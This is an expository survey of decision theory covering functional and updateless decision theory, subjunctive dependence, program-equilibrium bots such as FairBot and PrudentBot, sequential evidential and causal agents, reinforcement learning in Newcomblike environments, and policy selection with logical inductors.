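and always returning A is worth 10 − 10s. Treating the policy as a single variable settles how F(1) and F(2) vary together, but it does not tell the agent what s is.

UDT has the same gap. A participant in an early forum discussion compared two world programs for the transparent Newcomb problem. In one, the predictor calls S, the agent's own code. In the other, it calls a constant S₁ that in fact gives the same outputs as S. Both programs describe the same events, but if we suppose that S returns "two boxes" and leave S₁ unchanged, the box is empty in the first and full in the second. The choice of world program may therefore already determine whether the agent should take one box. Dai relied on the agent's mathematical intuition to recognise that S₁ is equivalent to S, but he did not specify that intuition.

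### Calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence with two calculators of different designs, on opposite sides of the globe, that both compute 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, although a cosmic ray might have disturbed a circuit. Neither display affects the other, but both depend on the value of the sum.

Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, which could be an ordinary common cause of their agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that two calculators on different sides of the universe would also agree, even if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. They take no position on what mathematical functions are, and say they posit one function behind both machines only to simplify the exposition.

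Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the lesion in the smoking problem is like the pink calculators, because it does not evaluate anyone's decisions. Newcomb's predictor does, so its prediction depends on the agent's decision function.

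They also borrow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "banana" contains three tokens of a single type, the letter a. A CDT agent intervenes on a token, its own action on this occasion, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type, so every instance changes together. In the published equation for FDT, the type includes only instances with the same input, but in the version where F is the whole policy, it includes instances with any input.

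### Copies, translations and coincidences

The easy case is an exact copy of the agent that receives the same input. In both versions of FDT, one variable then controls both actions, so both versions cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

In practice, two copies rarely observe exactly the same thing. Suppose each twin also sees its room number, 1 or 2, which has no bearing on the payoffs. As before, each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, and if only one cooperates, that twin gets −5 and the other gets 0. The published version of FDT has separate variables F₁ and F₂. Consider an agent that calculates from the prior, where it is equally likely to be in either room, and let r be the probability that F₂ is "cooperate". The two settings of F₁ are worth:

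Cooperate in room 1: (3r − 5)/2

Defect in room 1: −(r + 4)/2

Cooperating is better only if r is above ¼, so an agent that expects to defect in one room has a reason to defect in the other. An agent that ranks whole policies does not need r. Always cooperating is worth −1, always defecting is worth −2, and cooperating in only one room is worth −2.5.

The case is harder when the twin runs a different program that computes the same map from observations to actions, as one calculator might add digit by digit and another might count. F should then control both players' actions, but the agent has to recognise that it does. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* asks whether an agent could still do so if the other program were obfuscated or written in an unfamiliar programming language. No method works in general, because Henry Rice's 1953 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every pair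 of programs, whether they compute the same function.

Even computing the same map may not be enough. Suppose someone fills in a table of observations and actions by tossing coins, and by luck every entry matches what the agent would do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems' behaviour subjunctively depends on a function when both systems compute it, and the table returns the right action for every observation. But if the agent's function had a different output, the coins would presumably have landed the same way, so the match is a coincidence, like the colour of the calculators. A defender of FDT could deny that the table computes anything, but would then need an account of computation based on more than inputs and outputs.

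Agreement on the current input alone is weaker still. Addition and multiplication both return 4 when given 2 and 2, but the product does not depend on the sum. Likewise, a program that always cooperates will match an agent that cooperates today, but the agent should defect against it, because the program would cooperate anyway. The agent should cooperate if the other program runs the agent's function F in prisoner's dilemmas and something else in all other situations, because the program's action in this game then depends on F, even though its overall policy differs from the agent's.

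Dependence can also be partial. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If the opponent matches the agent with probability p, the expected value of cooperating is 2p and that of defecting is p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. Cooperating is therefore better when p is above ¾, and at 80% the values are 1.6 and 1.4. This calculation requires a graph in which the opponent's action depends on both the agent's algorithm and a random variable. A method that finds only perfect copies would miss the connection. Levinstein and Soares (2020) acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full specification of FDT needs both a theory of how similar two algorithms are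 and a theory of logical counterfactuals.

### What a machine computes

So far we have assumed that each machine computes a definite function. The philosopher William MacAskill denies this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it displays a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the minus sign means the same abroad, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it. If foreigners use the sign for positive numbers, both calculators compute the same function and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that the physical facts do not favour either description. If so, no physical fact determines whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and FDT recommends one box under one interpretation and two boxes under another.

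A commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a translation matches each output of one with an output of the other. If the agent's simulation is French, the agent can compare the pair "one box" and "une boîte" with the pair "two boxes" and "deux boîtes", without asking whether the two programs are the same. The reply works for this example whichever description of the foreign calculator is right, because even a calculator that negates the sum has a display that depends on the sum. FDT requires the prediction to depend on the agent's function, which it can do even if the predictor computes a different function.

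But MacAskill also has a more general worry, which translation makes worse. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if its states map onto the algorithm's states in the right way, and a process may have many such mappings. If part of the US economy were isomorphic to the FDT algorithm, an FDT agent that imagined a different output would also have to imagine a different economy, even though the economy is irrelevant to a choice between boxes. To exclude such cases, we would have to restrict the permitted translations, for instance by rejecting any translation so complicated that it does the computing itself. That would exclude the most contrived mappings, but it would not produce a sharp boundary.

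Abram Demski, a researcher who has written about UDT, replied to MacAskill that he himself needs facts about computation anyway. He thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are occurring in it, and that questions about which observer one might be also require such facts. He added that Bayesians already accept that a decision problem depends on a subjective prior, and that logical counterfactuals may be similarly subjective. But he conceded that more indeterminacy is worse than less, and that a satisfactory account should not make the economy depend on the agent's choice. His reply gives people who share his view of the mind a reason to look for an account of computation, but does not provide one.

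MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line between predictions and mere regularities where none exists. If a physical process determines both the contents of the box and people's tendency to one-box, and we gradually make it more like a predictor, FDT must at some point switch from recommending two-boxing to recommending one-boxing. Demski replied that any theory that picks the best option switches suddenly when one option's value overtakes the other's. This reply is convincing if dependence comes in degrees. He gives the example of a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. Suppose a Scottish agent two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If the agent's function had a different output, those readers might also have chosen differently, so the prediction would depend slightly on the agent's choice. The two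 options' values could then change smoothly as the dependence grew. But if a process either computes the agent's function or doesn't, the values themselves jump and the objection stands.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

When an FDT agent considers an option it won't choose, it supposes that a function returns something the function does not return. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *a* in this problem". Some possible agents do choose *a*, so this supposition is not contradictory. On Schwarz's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares assume without explanation that the agent is certain it follows FDT and holds this fixed whatever else it supposes.

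Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, traces the difference to an ambiguity in the phrase "the agent's algorithm". "If the president were taller" may mean that the person who is now president is taller, or that the country has a different, taller president. Similarly, "if the agent's algorithm returned a" may be about the function that the agent actually uses, in which case it supposes something impossible. Or it may be about whichever function the agent would be using, which could have been a different one. According to Kocurek, this second reading is arguably enough to produce FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion.

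The two readings coincide for an agent that is certain which function it runs and would remain certain under the supposition. Few people know their own decision procedure that well. Kocurek notes that an artificial agent with access to its source code might know its own, and that FDT's developers had such agents in mind.

His argument answers Schwarz when the predictor examines the agent, because if the agent had run a different algorithm, the predictor would have examined that one. A distant twin is more difficult, as it was for FDT′, because the twin could still be the kind of agent it is now if the agent were a different kind. The agent could hold fixed that the twin runs the same algorithm as the agent, and then both would change without the agent supposing anything mathematically false. But the agent would need a reason to hold that fixed rather than, say, the twin's action. If the twins'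 code has a common source, the agent can suppose that the source was different. If humans and aliens arrived at the same function independently, there is no common source, and FDT's impossible supposition seems to be the only one that connects them.

Schwarz also has doubts about impossible suppositions. If an agent supposes that FDT returns a while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic, its beliefs logically contradict the supposition. Its revised probabilities then break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. Kocurek suggests that the agent could treat the supposition as a change in what the supposition's terms mean. For instance, we can suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 7000 by letting the plus sign stand for a slightly different operation. The probabilities can then obey the usual axioms, provided we state the axioms in our own language rather than the agent's.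 He grants that only some reinterpretations are reasonable, and that which ones are depends on context. For FDT, a reasonable reinterpretation would have to change the predictor's calculation along with the agent's, so the agent must already know that the two are connected.

Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes FDT returns a in one problem may hold fixed what FDT returns in another. If not, FDT might recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Policy selection largely removes this worry for problems that differ only in what the agent observes, since each policy specifies a response to every observation. It does not help with problems that involve a different prior, because these have separate variables, and G must specify how they are related.

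### Fair and diagonal problems

A policy records what a program returns and omits everything else about it. If p is a program and π_p is the map it computes, ranking policies makes sense only if the payoff depends on p through π_p:

U(p) = v(π_p), for some function v

This can fail even without predictors. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* mentions an agent that might overheat because some choices take more computation than others. A fast program and a slow one can compute the same policy, but only the slow one damages its hardware. We could fix the description by including the running time in the action, so that "return a after a second" and "return a after an hour" become different elements of A.

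Other problems reward or punish the program directly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that rewards only agents that follow alphabetical decision theory, a rule that picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. They call such problems unfair because the reward depends on how agents decide, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends only on what they decide. They claim that FDT does better than its rivals in every fair problem where the agent's beliefs are accurate. MacAskill objects that they never define this class of problems precisely. Demski proposed a definition for single-player games in which the player's possible moves and information form a tree. The payoff in such a game depends only on the player's strategy, so an unfair problem cannot be described in this setting. In these games, UDT chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility under the prior.

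Outside that setting, the boundary is harder to draw. In an example of Schwarz's, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. A CDT agent in his place would have none and be happier. The fact that the son's existence depends on his father's behaviour is a weak reason for a defender of FDT to call the problem unfair. The payoff in the twin prisoner's dilemma also depends on someone else's behaviour, and FDT's supporters count that problem in its favour. A better reply is that the CDT agent benefits from having a father who followed FDT, since the son might not exist if both followed CDT.

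A problem can also be fair and still be impossible for a particular algorithm to win. Let T be any deterministic algorithm that chooses between two actions. Omega works out which action T takes in this very problem and pays $1,000,000 for the other one. The payoff depends only on the action, and an agent that does the opposite of T wins. T cannot win, because Omega pays only for the action T doesn't take. Mathematicians call this diagonalisation. No deterministic algorithm can therefore get the highest available payoff in every problem where payoffs depend only on actions. An algorithm that chose by tossing a coin Omega couldn't predict would win half the time.

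A forum contributor proposed an "anti-Newcomb" problem that targets UDT more subtly. Omega fills the opaque box if a UDT agent would take one box, whoever the actual player is:

| Player | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| UDT agent | One box | $1,000,000 |
| CDT agent | Two boxes | $1,001,000 |

The UDT agent faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, because Omega's simulation runs the same function as the agent. For the CDT agent, the simulation is of someone else, and its result is fixed. The contributor concluded that an agent should consider what its programmer ought to have built, given that the programmer had no influence over Omega's simulation, rather than identify itself by its source code alone. On this proposal, two agents with identical code would cooperate if their programmers' decisions were connected, but not if the code matched by chance. This conflicts with the case of the alien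 calculator, where a match without shared history was supposed to be enough.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and returns an action. An observation is therefore the text of a program. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this allows cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Let P be the program "if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". With the payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 used above, two players who both submit P get 2 each. If one of them submits anything else, P defects against it and that player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

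P's test is very strict. Let Q be a program that contains a stored copy of P's text, cooperates with any opponent whose text matches it, and defects against all others. P and Q return the same action for every possible input, so they compute the same policy. But they do not fare equally well:

| Programs | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| P against P | Both cooperate | 2, 2 |
| P against Q | P defects, Q cooperates | 3, 0 |
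| Q against Q | Both defect | 1, 1 |

Against an opponent that has submitted P, submitting P earns 2 and submitting Q earns 0. The payoff therefore depends on the program's text as well as its policy, and a player who ranks only functions from inputs to actions will overlook the difference. Even renaming a variable in P prevents cooperation, because each program checks whether the other's text matches its own, finds that it doesn't, and defects.

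In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if the system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then it also proves S.

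Let S be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If S is provable, then each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves S, and both programs cooperate. The argument depends on what each program tries to prove, not on how it is written, so two FairBots in different programming languages would still cooperate if their proof searches were long enough.

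FairBot defects against a program that always defects, but it cooperates with one that always cooperates, even though it could earn 3 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which before cooperating also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators and still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

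An agent that uses proof search can still treat two programs differently when they compute the same map. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the formal system, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Its search must be unlimited, like that of the idealised FairBot. If the system is consistent, this program always cooperates, so it computes the same map as a program that cooperates unconditionally. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so FairBot cannot prove that the program will cooperate. FairBot therefore defects against it but cooperates with the unconditional cooperator.

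## Policies over histories and the environments they act in

FairBot and PrudentBot act once, after reading one program. An agent that acts repeatedly needs a policy that also covers its later choices. The definition of a policy allows for this because an element of X includes everything the agent has learned so far. Let O be the set of observations the agent can make at one step. A history h is a finite sequence of past actions and observations, such as a₁o₁a₂o₂. If X is the set of histories, a policy maps each history to the next action.

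### Three sequential theories

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) apply EDT and CDT to agents of this kind. Their agent lives for m steps and wants to maximise the sum of the utilities u(o) of its observations. Its model of the world, P, contains a hidden state s that may influence both the agent's observations and its actions. P therefore assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions, and these probabilities must all be nonzero.

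The value of taking action a after history h and following policy π from then on is

V(h, a) = Σ P(o | …) · (u(o) + V(hao)), over all o in O

Here V(hao) is the value of the longer history hao, where the agent's next action is π(hao). It is zero once the m steps are over. The theories differ in how they fill the gap in P(o | …), and hence in what the agent believes about the hidden state:

| Theory | Probability of the next observation | Belief about the hidden state |
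|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(o \| h, a) | P(s \| h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(o \| h, a, π) | P(s \| h, a, π) |
| Causal | P(o \| h, do(a)) | P(s \| h) |

All three agents treat their past actions as evidence, because those actions are part of the history h. An action-evidential agent also treats its next action as evidence, and a policy-evidential agent treats all its planned actions as evidence. The policy-evidential agent conditions on π by conditioning on the set of histories in which every remaining action is the one π returns. Each theory recommends a policy that takes the highest-valued action at every history. The agent can find this policy by working backwards from the last step.

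The two evidential theories disagree in an example about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected. It can see a doctor, which removes any infection but lowers its utility by 4. If it doesn't, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise simply falls ill. Illness lowers utility by 10, and petting the kitten raises it by 1. According to P, an agent that meets a kitten pets it with probability 0.8 if infected and 0.2 if healthy.

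If an agent has skipped the doctor and met a kitten but doesn't pet it, the agent's probability of being infected is 1/21, so not petting is worth −10/21, or about −0.5. Petting raises the probability to 4/9 and is worth about −3.4. Both evidential agents would therefore not pet the kitten.

They differ over the doctor. The action-evidential agent conditions only on skipping the doctor, and concludes that it will fall ill without meeting a kitten with probability 0.4. Skipping is worth

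0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7 ≈ −4.3

which is worse than paying 4, so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent also conditions on its plan not to pet. This lowers the probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten to 10/31, and skipping is now worth

10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31 ≈ −3.5

The agent stays at home because it treats how it would act if it met a kitten as evidence that it doesn't need the doctor. (At one point Everitt and colleagues print 20/31 instead of 10/31, but their final value uses the correct figure.) A causal agent would pet the kitten. It values skipping the doctor at −4.4, so it sees the doctor.

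The figure of 10/31 depends on the formal model giving the agent a second yes-or-no choice even when it has already fallen ill and there is no kitten. This choice has no consequences, but P gives each answer probability ½, so only half of these histories agree with any given policy. If we delete the choice, all of them agree with the plan not to pet, because there is no kitten to pet. This raises the probability of falling ill first to 20/41 and makes skipping the doctor worth about −5.1, so the policy-evidential agent now sees the doctor.

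Agreeing with a policy therefore differs from having it. Suppose we instead give the agent's decision rule its own variable, as MacDermott and colleagues do, and that 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones have the rule of not petting. An agent that conditions on having this rule assigns infection a probability of 0.2, so skipping the doctor is worth −2. This result supports the verdict Everitt and colleagues intended and doesn't depend on idle choices.

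Conditioning on a policy does not make an agent updateless either. In another of their examples, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing in Newcomb's problem. At the start, a policy-evidential agent values "look, then take one box" at $990,000, as much as taking one box without looking. But once it had seen the contents, it would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so it would abandon the plan. It knows this, so it refuses to look.

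### Environments that respond to policies

Everitt and colleagues prove that it makes no difference to the next observation whether a causal agent intervenes on its whole policy or only on its next action. This is because, in their model, intervening on a policy means setting the remaining actions one after another, and actions affect only what comes later. The model has no variable for the policy, so nothing in it can depend on the policy except through the actions taken. The choice does make a difference in the graphs of MacDermott and colleagues, where an arrow runs from the decision rule to the prediction.

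Research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, usually assumes an environment with the same limitation. Its type is

S × A → Δ(O × S)

where S is a set of states and Δ(·) is the set of probability distributions over what is in the brackets. Given the current state and the agent's action, the environment produces an observation and a new state. The policy is not an input.

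The transparent Newcomb problem cannot have this type. The agent looks into the box before it acts, so the probability that the box is full would have to be the same for every policy, but in the problem it is 0.99 for some policies and 0.01 for others. We can imitate the original Newcomb problem with this type, because the agent sees what is in the opaque box only after choosing. The environment could fill the box after the choice, with probability 0.99 if the agent one-boxes and 0.01 if it two-boxes. But this makes the money an effect of the action, so CDT would take one box and the problem would no longer be a puzzle.

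To represent a predictor, we can use a map from policies to distributions over histories. If Π is the set of policies and H the set of complete histories, its type is

Π → Δ(H)

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the policy of taking one box only if it is full leads to the history "full, one box" with probability 0.99 and "empty, two boxes" with probability 0.01. The policy of always taking both boxes leads to "full, two boxes" with probability 0.01 and "empty, two boxes" with probability 0.99. The map must give probability zero to any history in which the agent departs from its policy.

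Every ordinary environment determines a map of this type, since we can run each policy in it and record how often each history occurs. Some maps of this type don't come from any ordinary environment. In an ordinary environment, changing what a policy does at h can change the probabilities only of histories that pass through h. The transparent Newcomb problem and counterfactual mugging both break this rule, just as each violates a premise of the one-step proof that action selection finds the best policy.

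In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent must reflect on itself to do well across many such environments, and propose measuring self-reflection by its average performance.

### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

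An agent that doesn't know how its environment responds to its policy might try to learn from experience. Many learning algorithms estimate the future reward from each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proved that such learners can settle on bad policies when rewards depend on the policy.

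Their result uses the concept of a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, no other action would do better than the ones it takes. Suppose that a learner's policy converges, its estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to, and it eventually almost always takes an action with the highest estimate. Then the policy it converges to must be ratifiable. If some other action were better under that policy, the learner would eventually estimate it to be better and switch.

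The best policy may not be ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the probability p that the agent takes one box. One-boxing earns 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, while two-boxing earns 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. The average rewards are:

One box: 10p

Two boxes: 15p + 5(1 − p) = 10p + 5

Whatever p is, two-boxing appears to be better by 5. But an agent that one-boxes with probability p earns an average of

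p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

so it does best by always taking one box. The only ratifiable policy is always to take two. A learner that converges therefore earns 5 per round instead of 10, and its estimates correctly tell it that one-boxing would be worse still, because they compare actions while holding the policy fixed.

A ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach one. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy gives each action probability 1/3. A common type of learner tends to move away from this policy when near it, and Bell and colleagues prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges. In simulations of some other problems, learners of the same type did converge when they reduced their exploration slowly enough.

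Bell and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as a practical case. In a trial where other drivers don't know which cars are cautious, caution may seem to prevent accidents with few drawbacks. Once drivers know that every car of that type is cautious, they may cut in front of those cars more often. Such a trial measures the effect of cautious actions under one policy, and that effect may differ under another.

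One remedy is to assign values to policies instead of actions. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) computes the value of each policy on a list that covers the range of one-boxing probabilities. With prizes of $1 and $10, it takes one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and two when it is below. But it already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn in this problem. The experiment shows that ranking policies leads to the right choice once the agent knows how rewards depend on them, but not how the agent could learn this. The implementation also handles only problems in which the state does not change.

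### The number of policies over time

Ranking policies one by one is feasible only for very short problems. Suppose an agent has two actions and makes one of two observations after each action, for ten steps. It makes its first choice after no observations, its second after one, and its last after nine, so the number of observation histories at which it must choose is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

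A deterministic policy picks one of two actions at each of the 1,023 observation histories, so there are 2^1023 policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. These histories leave out the agent's past actions because the agent can work them out from its policy and its observations. If histories include actions, there are 349,525 of them and 2^349,525 policies, but most of these policies differ only at histories that the agent would never reach.

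In an ordinary environment, the agent can work backwards, comparing two actions at each of the 349,525 histories, instead of searching through the policies. But an arbitrary map from policies to distributions over histories may give each policy a value unrelated to any other's, and writing down such a map could require a separate entry for every policy. In practice, an agent choosing among policies must therefore assume that its environment is simpler or settle for less than the best policy.

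### Improving one response at a time

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* belongs to a series of LessWrong posts that try to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. The series distinguishes plannable observations from unplanned ones. An agent can choose its response to a plannable observation, such as a sensor reading, in advance. It has no response ready for an unplanned observation, and many of these come from its own thinking. To choose a policy, the agent must estimate how useful each response would be and how its responses affect one another. These estimates influence what it does, just as a sensor reading would, but the policy it is choosing has no entries for them.

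The agent could add such entries, but it would then have a much larger table to fill in. Working out the best entries would also produce more estimates that the table didn't cover, so no policy can specify a response to all the thinking that went into choosing it.

The series therefore has the agent improve its response at the history it has reached instead of searching for the best complete policy. The agent starts with an estimate of what it does at other histories. It then works out which action it would be better to take slightly more often at the current one, counting the effects on other histories, and takes that action. To do this, it computes the slope of its expected utility with respect to the probability of each action.

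In one of the series's examples, an agent can accept a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. The agent's expected utility is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

The slope is 0.5 − 2p, so the agent fights if it thinks p is below ¼ and otherwise takes the safe reward. If it keeps its estimate of its own behaviour accurate, the estimate should stay near ¼, the best value of p.

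An agent that learns as it goes must also decide whether to rely on its current beliefs or its later ones. Waiting to choose usually helps, because the agent can fit its choice to what it has learned. In the umbrella example with a 30% chance of rain, an agent that must choose before it hears the forecast can get at most 77, while one that waits gets 84. Waiting can be worse if the agent expects its later estimates to be badly wrong, or if it faces an opponent who can see a commitment made now but cannot predict a choice made later.

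UDT1.01 handles this by separating the effects of an action and evaluating each with the beliefs of a different stage of the agent:

| Effect of the action | Beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|
| On what happens next | Its current beliefs |
| On something earlier, as when a predictor has already responded | The beliefs it had at the earlier time |
| On a different course of events, as in counterfactual mugging | Its latest beliefs from before it knew which course events would take |

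A fourth term corrects for mistakes that the earlier stages expected the later ones to make. Because the agent adds the terms together, its earlier beliefs don't bind it absolutely. For example, it might keep a promise even when a life is at stake, but break it to save the world.

This approach resembles a method of updating from infra-Bayesianism, the framework behind the 2026 experiment. An ordinary agent that learns h discards everything that would have happened otherwise. An infra-Bayesian agent also keeps the probability of reaching h and the expected utility it would have gained from not reaching h. In the umbrella example, a rainy forecast has probability 0.38, and days with a sunny forecast contribute 56. After a rainy forecast, the agent therefore values its options at

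Take: 0.38 × 73.7 + 56 ≈ 84

Leave: 0.38 × 36.8 + 56 ≈ 70

These are the values that the corresponding policies had before the forecast, so the agent's evaluations before and after the forecast agree. To get 56, the agent needs to know only what it would do after a sunny forecast, and a rough estimate of the total might be enough.

The series uses this idea to reduce how much information the agent has to keep. Suppose the effect of each response on the probability of each observation doesn't depend on the rest of the policy. A table of how every response affects every history then has roughly |A| × |O|^(2n) entries for n steps, or about 2.1 million in the ten-step problem. If the agent instead records only how each response affects its expected utility, it needs roughly |A| × |O|^n entries, or about 2,000. This number still grows exponentially with n. To avoid this, the agent would have to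 group similar histories, and *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* offers no principled way to do so.

With these savings, the agent is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. In the coin game, an agent gets the $10 or $20 it chooses only if its choices on heads and tails match. If it expects to choose $10 on one side, it does better to choose $10 on the other as well. Changing only one choice doesn't help, so the agent stays at $10, although UDT 1.1 would find the policy worth $20. The hope in the series is that agents rarely get stuck in this way when there are very many histories at which they could improve.

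The series also shows that, under certain assumptions, adding a little of UDT1.01 to the agent's behaviour at any history does at least as well as adding a little of any other algorithm. It describes these assumptions as worryingly strong. It also does not fully explain where the agent's beliefs should come from. The intended source is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them the longer it runs, but the series does not successfully combine it with UDT1.01.

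### Choosing a policy with early beliefs

Abram Demski had proposed a simpler way to use a logical inductor some years before, posting as abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. Let Pₙ be the inductor's beliefs after n steps of computation, and let f(n) be a much smaller number, such as log n. The agent first runs the inductor for f(n) steps and uses these early beliefs to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the later beliefs Pₙ as input and returns an action:

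π* = the π that maximises E(U | the agent's policy is π), according to the beliefs at f(n)

The agent does π*(Pₙ)

This is policy selection with the agent's later beliefs in place of the observation x. At the early stage, the agent decides how to use its later discoveries without having to know what they will be. It may choose a simple rule such as "take whichever action Pₙ rates highest". Occasionally the agent follows a random policy instead, so that it has some experience of policies it would not otherwise choose.

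In one version of counterfactual mugging, the coin's result is a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. If the early stage cannot compute the digit, it gives each result a probability of about ½ and chooses a policy of paying. The later stage computes the digit and learns that it has lost, but pays because it follows that policy.

The method also works in Newcomb's problem when the agent can think for longer than the predictor. Such an agent can simulate the predictor and find out what is in the box. If it then treats the contents as fixed, it takes both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. But if f(n) is small enough, the predictor can reproduce the early stage's choice of policy. The early stage therefore does best to choose a policy that takes one box whatever the later stage learns from its simulation.

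Both solutions depend on f. If the agent thinks for too long in the early stage, it already knows the digit or the prediction when it chooses a policy, but if it doesn't think for long enough, its beliefs are too poor to choose a sensible one. Demski calls the method a dirty trick for this reason and gives no principle for choosing f. A slower-growing f covers more problems, but the agent takes longer to reach good policies. The agent also cannot replace a bad policy in the later stage unless the policy allows for this.

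Slowing f down does not help with every problem. In one that Demski calls Troll Bridge, staying put is worth 5 and crossing a bridge is worth 10, but if the agent is following a random policy as part of its exploration, a troll blows up the bridge and crossing is worth 0. The agent should cross whenever it isn't exploring. But if it had a proof that crossing leads to 0, it would choose a policy of staying put. It would then cross only while exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent can therefore prove that if "crossing leads to 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, which allowed two FairBots to cooperate, it can then prove that crossing leads to 0, so it stays put. As long as f keeps growing, the early stage eventually finds this proof. Paul Christiano doubted the argument in a comment, and Demski agreed that it needed more thorough checking.

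In a later comment, Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier stage could decide how the early stage should choose. Martín Soto replied that adding stages would better protect the agent from learning too much too soon, but the first stage would make sillier decisions. He thought no choice of f could avoid this trade-off in general, because an agent would need to know in advance which information it wanted to use, and it could normally find that out only by thinking about the information.

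## Randomised policies and repeated observations

A policy π: X → A leaves nothing to chance, yet the best way to deal with the monster was to fight it with probability ¼. An agent can randomise in two ways, which have different types:

- A lottery over policies has type Δ(X → A). The agent draws one function π at the start and follows it throughout.
- A randomised policy has type X → Δ(A). It assigns a probability distribution over actions to each observation, and the agent draws a new action each time it observes something.

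Game theorists call the first a mixed strategy and the second a behavioural strategy.

In the umbrella problem with a 30% chance of rain, it makes no difference whether the agent randomises before or after hearing the forecast. A lottery that gives probability ½ to always taking the umbrella and ½ to never taking it is worth (77 + 70)/2 = 73.5, and so is tossing a coin after hearing the forecast. The lottery makes the responses to the two forecasts match, but this doesn't change the value because the agent hears only one forecast a day.

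### Kuhn's theorem

A lottery over policies and a randomised policy can give different results when an agent acts more than once. Suppose an agent goes left or right in the morning and again in the evening, and a lottery gives probability ½ to going left both times and ½ to going right both times. If the agent remembers its morning choice, it can get the same result from a randomised policy by tossing a coin in the morning and repeating that choice in the evening. If it has forgotten, it can only toss another coin, and its two choices match only half the time.

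An agent has perfect recall if any two histories it cannot tell apart contain the same sequence of its own observations and actions. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for such an agent, every lottery over policies has an equivalent randomised policy, which gives each outcome the same probability as the lottery does, and that every randomised policy has an equivalent lottery. To convert a lottery, we give each action the probability that a policy drawn from the lottery would choose it, given that the policy would also have taken all the actions the agent remembers taking.

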